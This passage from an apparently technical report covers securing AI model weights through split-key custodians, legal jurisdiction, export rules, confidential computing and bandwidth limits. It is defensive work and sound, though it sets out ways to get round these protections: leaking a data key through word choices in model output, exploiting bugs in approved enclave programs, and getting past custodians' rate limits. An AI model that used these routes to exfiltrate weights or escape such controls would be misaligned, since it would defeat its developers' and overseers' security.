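| 2 of 3 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.999% | 5 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 99.9% | 8.6 hours | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 95.1% | 18 days | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of five custodians is therefore far more reliable than relying on one, which is a good commercial argument for splitting the key. Requiring four makes the system harder to corrupt and is still more reliable than a single custodian. Requiring all five gives each custodian a veto but makes the model depend on even the worst-run service. Signal can require all three clouds because people rarely need to recover a secret and can try again later.

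The five-minute figure depends on the custodians failing independently. If a failure in a shared cloud region, network provider or piece of software takes them all offline for 0.1% of the year, the downtime rises to nearly nine hours. A faulty update that all five install on the same morning could easily cause an outage that long. Custodians should stagger their updates and avoid hosting their services in the same place.

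### Restarting thousands of machines

A developer with 10,000 inference machines might have to restart all of them after a power failure. If each machine contacts every custodian, each custodian receives 10,000 requests almost at once. In tests by Connell and colleagues, the slowest of SVR3's three server groups handled about 1,000 recoveries a second. At that rate, 10,000 requests would take ten seconds. Checking GPU reports would add to this, but loading the weights would probably take longer, since a machine loading 10 gigabytes a second needs 100 seconds to load a terabyte.

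If someone at each custodian had to spend one minute on every request, the restart would take a week of continuous work, so a large service needs automatic release.

A developer can also reduce the number of requests by caching the data key. The custodians could release the key to one attested coordinator in each data centre, and the coordinator would check the other machines before passing it to them. MarbleRun, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems, uses such a coordinator to distribute secrets to enclaves. Edgeless Systems' *Setting up Azure Managed HSM for MarbleRun* shows how the coordinator gets its own key from Azure after attesting. The sample rule accepts any coordinator that has Edgeless' signature and meets a minimum version, so Edgeless could sign one that leaks keys. The rule checks the version with a "greater than or equal to" test, so anyone copying it should check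 that Azure now enforces such tests.

Custodians who release a key to a coordinator should approve the coordinator's exact measurement, and the measured program should include the rule for which other machines can get the key. Otherwise, the coordinator's administrator could loosen that rule and get the key without asking any custodian. Even with a well-built coordinator, the custodians know less, because they see one request instead of thousands and can't independently tell which machines have the weights.

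Caching also delays the effect of a withdrawn approval. Suppose cached keys expire after 24 hours and machines renew them every 12. All the custodians can then be offline for 12 hours before any running machine has to stop, but a machine may keep its key for up to 24 hours after they withdraw approval. A shorter expiry would cut off a vulnerable program sooner but make outages more disruptive. As with OPAQUE's renewals, expiry works only if the program erases the key.

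### When approval becomes a formality

Custodians who release keys automatically can still protect the weights if they carefully judge each proposed change to the release rule. A developer that wants to run a program that leaks the weights has to get the program's measurement onto all three custodians' lists, and somebody at each custodian should examine the program before adding it.

This protection is easy to lose, even with five organisations named as custodians. If the custodians install the developer's key-release software and let it update itself, the developer can send them all a version that forwards their shares. If their servers copy the developer's list of approved measurements every night, the developer sets the rules for all five. Hosting the services in cloud accounts that the developer administers would be just as bad. In each case, the developer can decrypt the weights alone,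 and the custodians might not find out until later.

Limits on the number of releases help custodians notice unusual activity, but a requester can exceed one custodian's limit by sending requests to different groups of custodians. Connell and colleagues prove a bound for PIN guesses that also applies here. If n custodians each answer at most u requests a day and a release takes k answers, the most releases anyone can get in a day is nu/k, rounded down. With five custodians, a threshold of three and a limit of 30 each, that is 50 releases a day rather than 30. A thief needs only one release, which would look like an ordinary restart. Custodians could make it easier to notice by requiring the data-centre operator to announce planned restarts and matching each request to a machine on the schedule.

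An auditor can test whether the custodians exercise any judgement by asking them to approve a program that obviously exports the weights. The auditor should use a test key and give no warning. If three custodians approve the program, the developer could get one that really leaks the weights approved just as easily.

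## Choosing custodians in different organisations and countries

Even if a custodian examines every program carefully, a court or its owner can order it to release its share of the key, or a bad update from its supplier can compromise it. If three of five custodians are enough to release the key, an authority, owner or supplier that controls three can get the weights. Adding custodians therefore helps only if they are not all exposed to the same authority, owner or supplier.

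### What custodians should not have in common

Two custodians are independent if no single person, company or authority can make both release a key. A developer can test this by comparing the custodians on five points.

| What to compare | Question to ask | How a pair of custodians can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who can appoint the directors or cut off the money? | The same investor controls both |
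| Staff | Could one person act for both? | Both pay the same contractor to run their servers |
| Suppliers | Whose hardware, cloud and network does each need? | Both use HSMs from one maker, which signs the firmware |
| Software | Who wrote the release service, and who can update it? | Both install one company's updates automatically |
| Courts | Which governments can give orders to the custodian, its parent or its officers? | One is a Californian company and the other is a Texan company's Irish subsidiary |

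Few groups of custodians would pass every test. Amazon and Google, for example, know how to run key services, but both have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so neither is an obvious custodian for Claude's weights. There are also few large HSM makers. A realistic aim is to keep the number of custodians who share any one supplier or jurisdiction below the decryption threshold. If decryption takes three of five custodians, no more than two should use the same make of HSM, use the same cloud or be subject to the same courts.

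The developer should also not be able to replace custodians by itself. If its contract lets it dismiss three of them and name their successors, it can choose three that are friendly to it. Moving shares to new holders requires the participation of k old holders, so custodians can prevent this by refusing to transfer shares to a successor that fails the tests.

### Why a foreign subsidiary may not count

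The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that an American technology company could not withhold data just because it was on a server abroad. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* explains that orders to certain technology providers cover data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication White Paper CLOUD Act* calls this a long-standing principle and says the Act did not change which companies are subject to US jurisdiction.

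A key share held by a developer's foreign subsidiary is, for practical purposes, still within reach of the courts in the developer's home country. If a Californian developer gives a share to its subsidiary in Dublin, a US court can order the parent company to produce it. The parent can then instruct the subsidiary's directors to send the share, and replace them if they refuse. Irish law might forbid the transfer, but the company cannot be relied on to follow Irish law over the US order.

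It is harder to judge whether a company controls data held by an organisation it does not own. Some US courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) warns that this unclear standard may lead cautious investigators to rely on slow treaty requests, while bolder ones demand more than the law entitles them to. Custodians should plan for the second, broader test. If the developer's engineers administer a Swiss foundation's server, a court might decide that the developer controls the key share stored on it.

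To address this problem, Microsoft offered a German cloud from 2016 in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, but a developer could apply the same principle by giving an outside company the only means of access.

A foreign company with no American parent may still be subject to US courts if it does enough business in the United States. The safest foreign custodian is therefore one with no American office, subsidiary or customers, such as a university or a public archive. The CLOUD Act covers providers of communications and remote computing, so it might not apply to a university. But US courts apply much the same test of control to ordinary subpoenas, so the university still needs to avoid ties that would put it under their jurisdiction.

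### Treaty requests and friendly governments

If a US court cannot reach a custodian, the US government can ask the custodian's own government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The foreign authorities then decide under their own law. Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later* notes that this route remains available even where a faster one exists.

The faster route comes from the second part of the CLOUD Act, which lets two countries agree that investigators in one may send orders directly to providers in the other. The United States has since made agreements of this kind with the UK and Australia. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act* (2019), such agreements cover only serious crime and exclude civil, administrative and commercial inquiries. They must also be "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require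 decryption nor stop a government from ordering it under its own laws.

Both routes exist to collect evidence of crimes. A government that wanted the weights for its armed forces, as the Pentagon might have in February 2026, would not be investigating a crime, so it would have to persuade the other government to help for some other reason. An ally might agree. Any government that did agree could use whatever powers it has at home. The US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that private key holders are subject to the laws of the government where they operate.

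If a custodian is in another country, a government that wants the custodian's share has to make a diplomatic request instead of relying on a court order. This helps because diplomacy takes time and the other government can refuse, but it is much weaker than the mathematics that protects the share.

A government could instead pressure the developer to send the custodians an ordinary-looking request, and a secrecy order might forbid the developer to explain. Custodians can ask the developer's executives to state in writing that no government order prompted an unusual request, and treat silence as grounds for refusing it.

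### How much a shared government matters

An illustrative calculation shows what the test of separate courts is worth. The probabilities are invented. Suppose each of five custodians has a 0.1 chance of yielding to pressure in a given period, and decryption takes three. If they yield independently, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Now suppose three of the five custodians answer to one government, which has a 0.1 chance of making all three comply. The chance of decryption is then 0.1, because those three can meet the threshold on their own and the other two cannot. The developer is about as safe with these five custodians as with one.

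| Who has authority over the five custodians | Chance that at least three yield |
|---|---|
| Five different governments | 0.0086 |
| One government over two, and three other governments | 0.028 |
| Two governments over two each, and a third over one | 0.028 |
| One government over three, and two other governments | 0.1 |

Sharing a government between two custodians roughly triples the risk, which may be tolerable. Sharing it among three removes nearly all the benefit.

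Governments can also act together. If there is a 0.02 chance of a crisis in which all five cooperate, the total risk rises from 0.0086 to about 0.028, and most of it comes from the crisis. Custodians in five closely allied countries are therefore less independent than they appear.

### Clipper and its two agencies

The US government tried split custody with the Clipper chip, proposed in 1993, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, split into two components, and an investigator needed both. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), Attorney General Janet Reno named the two holders as NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury.

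An agency with a wiretap sent both holders a written request that gave the chip's serial number and certified that the wiretap was lawful. An attorney on the investigation had to confirm it. Each holder then sent its component, and a special device combined the two.

The split was sound because one component was no help in decrypting a call, so a corrupt clerk at the Treasury could not listen to anybody. But Commerce, the Treasury and the FBI all belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. The system required both holders to take part, but one government controlled them both. The National Research Council adds that a breach of the release procedures would not have given a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence, which left the holders' own diligence as the main safeguard.

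Critics objected to having only government holders, and NIST said that a working group was considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments. By early 1996, AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone units, some without the chip.

The US government's plans for later escrow agents are more useful to a developer than Clipper itself, because they describe a custodian that a government finds easy to deal with. The FBI wanted agents to operate in the United States, keep its requests confidential, and release keys within hours in an emergency. Draft criteria from 1995 barred foreign companies from holding keys for products sold in the country, along with any company that had a foreign officer or was more than a quarter foreign-owned. Those conditions suited a system meant to give the government access, so a developer choosing custodians to keep a government out should look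 for nearly the opposite.

### Micali's trustees

Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, proposed a more careful arrangement in *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1993). Each user chooses a private key and splits it among five trustees, all of whom must cooperate to recover it. Each trustee can check its piece without seeing the others. NIST later agreed in principle to license Micali's patents for Clipper, which settled concerns he had raised about possible infringement, according to NIST's *Patent Agreement Removes Perceived Barrier To Telecommunications Security System* (1994).

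Micali suggested that the trustees might be federal judges, or bodies as different as Congress, the judiciary and a civil rights group. The mixed group is much better, because federal judges would all follow the same Supreme Court ruling. A civil rights group would have to obey it too, but it would be more likely to fight the case first and tell the press. Micali considered it "absolutely remote" that an adversary could corrupt five judges out of five, which is fair if the adversary is a criminal offering bribes.

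He also considered totalitarian governments. He conceded that the trustees might then routinely conspire, but argued that a dictator would ban strong encryption anyway, so ordinary systems would fare no better. This argument is less convincing for model weights, because custodians abroad could keep holding their shares after the developer's own government changed for the worse, provided that nobody in the developer's country could replace them.

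The trustees do not restrain the user, because the user creates the key and keeps it. For model weights, the developer would be the user, so the key would have to be generated jointly instead.

### Who would control the keys across borders?

In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, again called for access to encrypted data. In *Keys Under Doormats*, fifteen security specialists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) explained why they thought such access would be dangerous.

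"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on government access to encrypted data, suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to such access. It asks whether both governments would hold keys to data passing between the United States and China, whether they could accept a single escrow agent, and, if so, whether one government's approval would be enough or both would have to agree. An AI developer has to answer similar questions when it chooses its custodians and decides how many of them must approve a key's release.

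Some of their other objections apply less strongly to weights, because they concerned a system covering millions of products and thousands of police agencies. A developer might have a few dozen important keys and five custodians. Building a system that small is difficult but not absurd.

Their point about speed does apply to model weights. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but investigators wanted access too quickly for either. AI developers also want fast access, so custodians would automate routine releases and scrutinise only changes to the release rule.

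Abelson and colleagues also describe the misuse of a wiretapping capability built into a communications system. Insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and journalists, and the motive seems to have been money. Similarly, if custodians created an emergency key for one government, people other than its officials might use it.

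### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. Swiss neutrality helped it appeal to customers who distrusted both Washington and Moscow. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They weakened many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the 1990s, the CIA stayed until 2018, and journalists exposed the operation in 2020.

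Neither the company's address nor the official register would have revealed this, and most of the company's employees did not know. A developer choosing a custodian should therefore ask for the names of the people who ultimately own and finance it, and be wary of a foundation that will not give them. Even then, a well-funded intelligence service might provide convincing false answers.

Split custody limits a false custodian to one share, but a false supplier like Crypto AG could do far more damage. If an intelligence service secretly owned the company that made every custodian's HSM, it could obtain all five shares even if the custodians behaved perfectly. The developer should investigate the HSM makers and the people who wrote the release software at least as thoroughly as the custodians.

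### The power to block

Custodians who can refuse an improper request can also refuse a proper one. Releasing the key takes k approvals from the n custodians, and blocking its release takes n − k + 1 refusals, so raising k makes release harder and blocking easier.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose again that there are five independent custodians, each with a 0.1 chance of yielding to improper pressure and a 0.1 chance of refusing or failing to help when it should.

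| Threshold | Chance of an improper release | Refusals needed to block | Chance of being blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 3 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.41 |

Micali's basic scheme needs every trustee to recover a key, so any one of them can block recovery. He noted that other versions could work even if some trustees died or accidentally destroyed their pieces.

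If decrypting the weights requires k of n custodians, a government that controls k of them can decrypt the weights, and one that controls n − k + 1 can block decryption. In a three-of-five scheme, a government can control at most two custodians without gaining either power. In a four-of-five scheme, the limit is one, because two refusals are enough to block decryption.

The ability to block key release would give serious leverage if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Custodians could demand money, and a government in a trade dispute could order custodians on its territory to stop answering key requests. Machines already running the model would continue until their cached keys expired, which would give the developer a little time to negotiate.

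Custodians can also be right to refuse. If a model turned out to be dangerous, withholding the key could prevent new machines from starting it, even against the developer's wishes.

Wrongly refusing to release a key is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a custodian can change its decision later but nobody can recall decrypted weights. That favours a threshold above half. Destroying a share is also much more serious than withholding it, because a withheld share can still be provided later. Contracts should therefore let custodians refuse but forbid them to delete anything on their own.

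A second group could hold a backup, as the DNS root's recovery share holders do. Under the same invented assumptions, a separate group of seven with a threshold of five would add about 0.0002 to the chance of an improper release. The extra risk is small only if the backup holders are independent of the first group and of each other. If the developer's lawyers keep the backup, the developer can bypass all the custodians.

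### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most specific proposal to divide weights among states. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses as a template Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded to own and run a global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, though Forethought admits that the details are almost certainly wrong.

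The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. "If technically feasible", each member would receive part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. These arrangements are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres and keeping the AI for itself.

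Decryption requires two-thirds of the nine members, so any six can decrypt and any four can block decryption. Under the project's voting rule, the United States can block decisions such as releasing weights, because it has 52% of the equity and these decisions require two-thirds of the votes. But six other members could combine their key shares and decrypt the weights without it.

To make the key match the votes, the members could split it with XOR into two pieces, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight with a threshold of five. Decryption would then require the United States and five others. The United States could block decryption alone, a power it would probably demand before joining.

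The voting rule may also restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought all of the 23% offered to new investors, and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Under the treaty's wording, the United States might be able to decide alone, which would leave the split key as the strongest check on it.

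The choice of members weakens that check. Five of the nine belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that shares intelligence. If nine independent members each had a 0.1 chance of agreeing to an improper decryption, the chance of getting six would be about 0.00006. If the Five Eyes acted as a bloc with a 0.1 chance of agreeing, they would need only one of the other four, and the chance would be

0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.034,

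which is more than 500 times higher. Forethought chose these countries because they already share secrets or make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and because the United States might accept them. Those are good reasons for an alliance, but the first is a poor one for a set of custodians.

It is also unclear what each member would hold. An early suggestion, in a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, was to distribute encrypted chunks of the weights. If each member held a ninth of the files, one missing chunk would make the model incomplete, so the two-thirds rule would not work unless the chunks were encoded with redundancy. Splitting the key is simpler. Every member could keep the whole encrypted terabyte of weights as a backup, plus a key share of about 32 bytes.

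Splitting the key does not protect a model that is already running in an American data centre, because the weights are in memory and the United States controls the building. The kill switches are meant for that situation, and they would have to work before soldiers or engineers could reach the machines.

The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a more modest arrangement between countries. The owner of a model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines inside an Intel enclave. The hardware hides the weights from the borrower and lets the owner switch the model off. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, built a demonstration but says it was too slow and too exposed to hardware attacks to deploy. The United States could lease models to allies this way without giving them the weights. But it would keep the power to decrypt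 the weights and to block their use, so an ally that built its public services on a leased model might come to regret relying on it.

### Sending weights and keys out of the United States

Custodians abroad are useful only if the developer may lawfully send them something. US export rules treat encrypted files leniently and their keys strictly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing controlled technology abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

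- it is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it, and no third party gets the means of decryption;
- the encryption meets US government standards or is equally effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country on a list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China and Russia.

A developer could therefore keep encrypted weights in London without a licence, as long as the key stayed with the developer. Letting someone abroad access the file in its encrypted form does not count as an export either.

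That exemption does not cover the key. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016) requires the same authorisation for sending access information as for sending the technology itself, if the sender knows that an unauthorised release would result. Access information includes decryption keys and passwords, according to Deloitte (2017). A related rule, which JD Supra reproduces, covers anyone who uses access information to cause a release, including a release to themselves.

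Neither section mentions shares of a key. One share reveals nothing, so a developer could argue that it is not a means of decryption and that sending it abroad needs no licence. The argument gets weaker with each share sent. In a three-of-five scheme, three foreign custodians can decrypt together, and the developer knows it. The encrypted file might then lose its exemption too, because third parties would together hold the means of decryption. Keeping the number of foreign shares below the threshold would ease the legal position. But if the other custodians are all American, it would leave the US government with enough shares to block decryption and possibly enough to decrypt. In a three-of-five scheme with two custodians abroad, the government could do both.

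A licence is necessary only if the rules control the weights. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control starts at 10²⁶ training operations. The control exempts openly published models and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

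The bureau announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It did not say then what would happen to the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau had still not formally rescinded the rule and was simply not enforcing it. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule because it remains legally in effect.

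A developer could probably send shares abroad today, but it would be relying on the government not to object. It would be wiser to get a written answer from the bureau before generating the key, and to have that answer cover replacement custodians. Otherwise, a later administration could stop new foreign custodians from receiving shares, and the group would shrink each time a foreign custodian left.

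## Unencrypted weights before and after the key is released

Custodians control only the copies of the weights encrypted under their key. If the developer kept a copy from before encryption, it can use that copy without the custodians' approval. Anyone who extracts the weights from a machine running the model doesn't need their approval either.

### Where the unencrypted copies come from

Training adjusts the weights over and over, so they stay unencrypted in the memory of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some of those chips will fail, so the developer regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume.

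A checkpoint is usually much larger than the finished model. A common method stores about 12 bytes per parameter: four for a precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. For a trillion parameters, that is

10¹² × 12 bytes = 12 terabytes.

A developer that saves a checkpoint every three hours for 90 days writes 720 of them. It will delete most, but a checkpoint from the last week of training is nearly as useful to a thief as the final version.

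More copies appear after training:

| Stage | What happens to the weights | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Every step rewrites them | Checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning | A program reads them and writes an adjusted version | A new full copy, or a small file of changes |
| Evaluation | Testers run the model | Copies on the test machines |
| Compression | A program rewrites them with less precision | A smaller copy that works almost as well |
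| Interpretability research | Researchers study the weights and the values they produce inside the model | Copies on research machines |
| Deployment | Servers load them | Copies in each data centre |

Evaluators can often work with only prompts and answers, but compression needs the whole set of weights, and much interpretability research needs direct access to them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Nothing a developer later did with keys would affect a laptop copy from 2025.

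### Destroying the originals

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to prevent a model's owner from accessing the weights. One is to train on ordinary servers with hardened security, encrypt the finished weights, and immediately destroy the unencrypted ones. They call this "best-effort" because someone who gets into the servers during training can still copy the weights.

A developer could do this today without new hardware, but would have trouble proving it to anyone else, because nothing it produces can prove that it has no second copy. Storage systems also make copies automatically, in backups, caches and replicas at other sites, so even an honest developer could miss one.

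In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to prove that a small embedded device holds no other data. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device must return a checksum that it can calculate only if it stored all of it. If the memory is the size the verifier assumes, there is no room for anything else. The proof covers only that device, so it can't rule out data on a hard drive in another building.

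Outside custodians would have better evidence if they were present from the first day of training. They could list every storage device, control the network connections, and watch the developer destroy the drives. Encrypting each checkpoint under a key in the custodians' HSM would also help, because destroying the key would make every copy encrypted under it unreadable. The custodians would still have to check that the training machines wrote nothing unencrypted, and the job would last for months.

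Even without the original weights, the developer would still have the training data and code, and could train a similar model without anyone's consent. This would be slow and expensive, costing roughly as much as training the original.

### Training inside a TEE

The other way is to train the model inside TEEs, so that the weights never exist unencrypted anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design open. A version with several custodians might work like this:

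1. The custodians review the training program and add its measurement to their lists.
2. The training machines attest to one another and set up encrypted connections.
3. The program generates a data key inside a TEE, encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves, and wraps the data key with the custodians' public key.
4. If a machine fails, its replacement attests to the custodians, gets the data key and loads the latest checkpoint.
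5. At the end, the program encrypts the finished weights in the same way and erases its own copies.

The developer supplies the program and the data but never receives the weights. This has to be true from the start of training, because a developer that trains the base model outside TEEs and uses them only for fine-tuning still has the base model and can repeat the fine-tuning outside the TEEs.

Approving a training program would be much harder than approving an inference program, because researchers change training code often, sometimes in the middle of a run, and the custodians would have to review each change. Fine-tuning, compression and interpretability programs would need approval as well. Interpretability research would probably suffer most, because researchers tend to write a few lines of code, look at the results and decide what to try next.

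Engineers would also lose some of the tools they use to find out why a training run is slow. NVIDIA's confidential mode deliberately disables detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions because they could leak protected data (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

### What protection costs in speed

Running a model in a TEE slows it by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the hardware and especially the software. H200 chips are from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and B200 and B300 chips are from the newer Blackwell generation. All the tests below used Intel TDX on the CPU.

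| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters; 128 tokens in and 128 out; batches of 1 to 64 | 63%, falling to 35% with larger batches |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters; up to 32 requests at once | About 1%; 6.5% at worst |
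| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters; 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | The same | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters; 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as it does normally. Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, where each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

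185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The same step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so this was a large delay. Engineers can avoid most of it by recording a sequence of commands that the GPU then replays as one. Standard software also made the GPU wait after each step while the processor collected the new tokens. Asad and Grunseid's patches let the GPU keep working instead of waiting.

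With several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software cannot remove. The overhead occurs mostly while the model processes the prompt, so it is a larger percentage of the total time when answers are short. On eight B200s, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% in a single run with answers of 2,048 tokens. Repeated runs at the longer length gave the 3% in the table.

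Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both have a reason to prefer low figures. But Asad and Grunseid published their bad results too, and they compared runs on the same machine, changing only whether the protection was on. Their explanation suggests that the Hopper result may also be partly a software problem, though Schambach and colleagues used different serving software and a small model. A developer with well-tuned Blackwell servers should expect to lose a few percent of its inference capacity, a modest loss in exchange for protecting a frontier model.

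### Training across many servers

Asad and Grunseid also trained models on their eight B200s. A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13%. A model of about 43 billion parameters with a different design slowed by 11%. The first model's slowdown rose to 24% when they used less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which developers often choose because it is faster.

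Frontier training uses thousands of servers, but neither Asad and Grunseid nor NVIDIA measured two or more working together. NVIDIA's confidential mode supports at most eight GPUs and blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data going to another server must pass through both servers' processors, over the slow encrypted channel.

For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose many servers each train a full copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and average their proposed adjustments after every step. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments come to 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each of a server's eight GPUs. The usual way of averaging makes each GPU send roughly twice that. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second through the encrypted channel in one test and 3.5 in another, so sending 20 gigabytes would take between two and six seconds.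 Adding that to a step of about 16 seconds would slow training considerably, unless most of the sending could happen while the GPUs were still calculating.

The TDISP standard would let a GPU and a network card join the TEE directly and avoid this detour, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it. Developers that train on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium face a more basic obstacle, because those chips lack comparable protection.

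### What an approved program can leak

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically "a one-time startup event". The program may then run for weeks, and its launch measurement stays the same if an attacker breaks into it during that time. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep verifying attestations while the system runs. Repeated checks would expose a machine that had restarted with different software, but a launch measurement would not reveal an intruder who had altered only the program's memory.

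Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways to break in. The program might mishandle a malformed request or model file. The parts that fetch keys and look up network addresses are also exposed, because the host controls the network and can send them malicious replies. Bugs in the operating system or in a library such as PyTorch could also let an attacker in. An attacker who exploits one of these can run code where the weights are unencrypted, without using any of the attacks on TEE memory described earlier.

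Some approved programs have to export sensitive data. A fine-tuning program must write the new weights somewhere, and an interpretability program must show researchers what is happening inside the model. A program that only returns text is easier to check, but it can also hide secret data in that text. For example, where two words would fit equally well, a malicious program could choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1.

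A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At one bit per token, a service that produced a million tokens a second would need about three months to leak that much in its output. A thief who already had the encrypted files would need only the 256-bit data key, which at the same rate would fit in about 200 words of ordinary text.

### Limiting outbound bandwidth

RAND's example limit on outbound data, 400 kilobytes an hour, would be far too tight for a busy inference service. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes

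10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. The defenders have that long to notice, provided the thief uses the whole allowance. The limit must also leave room for the model's answers, which take about four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time after compressing it by half | Tokens per second the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days | 25,000 |
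| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 250,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 14 hours | 2.5 million |

Limiting outbound capacity works best for a model that only a few thousand researchers use. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs far more of it. A thief who could send a different part of the weights from each of ten sites would also finish in a tenth of the time.

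Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before sending them, or summarising results inside the secure environment. They have not settled on a number for the limit.

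The data key is small enough to get past any such limit, so the encrypted weights should stay behind the limit too. A thief with the key would then still have to move a terabyte of data. A developer that keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage instead relies entirely on the key to protect them.

Bandwidth limits are a good defence against hackers and employees who try to steal the weights over the network. They do much less to restrain the developer, which owns the equipment and can raise the limit or carry a drive out of the building. To restrain the developer too, an outside custodian would have to control the hardware and inspect what leaves the site.

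### Weight enclaves

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues put the bandwidth limit at the edge of a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work happen inside weight enclaves, and systems that don't need direct access to the weights stay outside.

The draft allows only tested and signed code to run in an enclave and bans interactive coding there. Instead of typing a command, seeing what it does to the weights, and typing another, researchers have to write a program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before sending it in. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many research experiments, and would keep those in confined environments outside the enclaves. That preserves some of the speed of ordinary research, but work that needs the weights most directly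 would be considerably slower.

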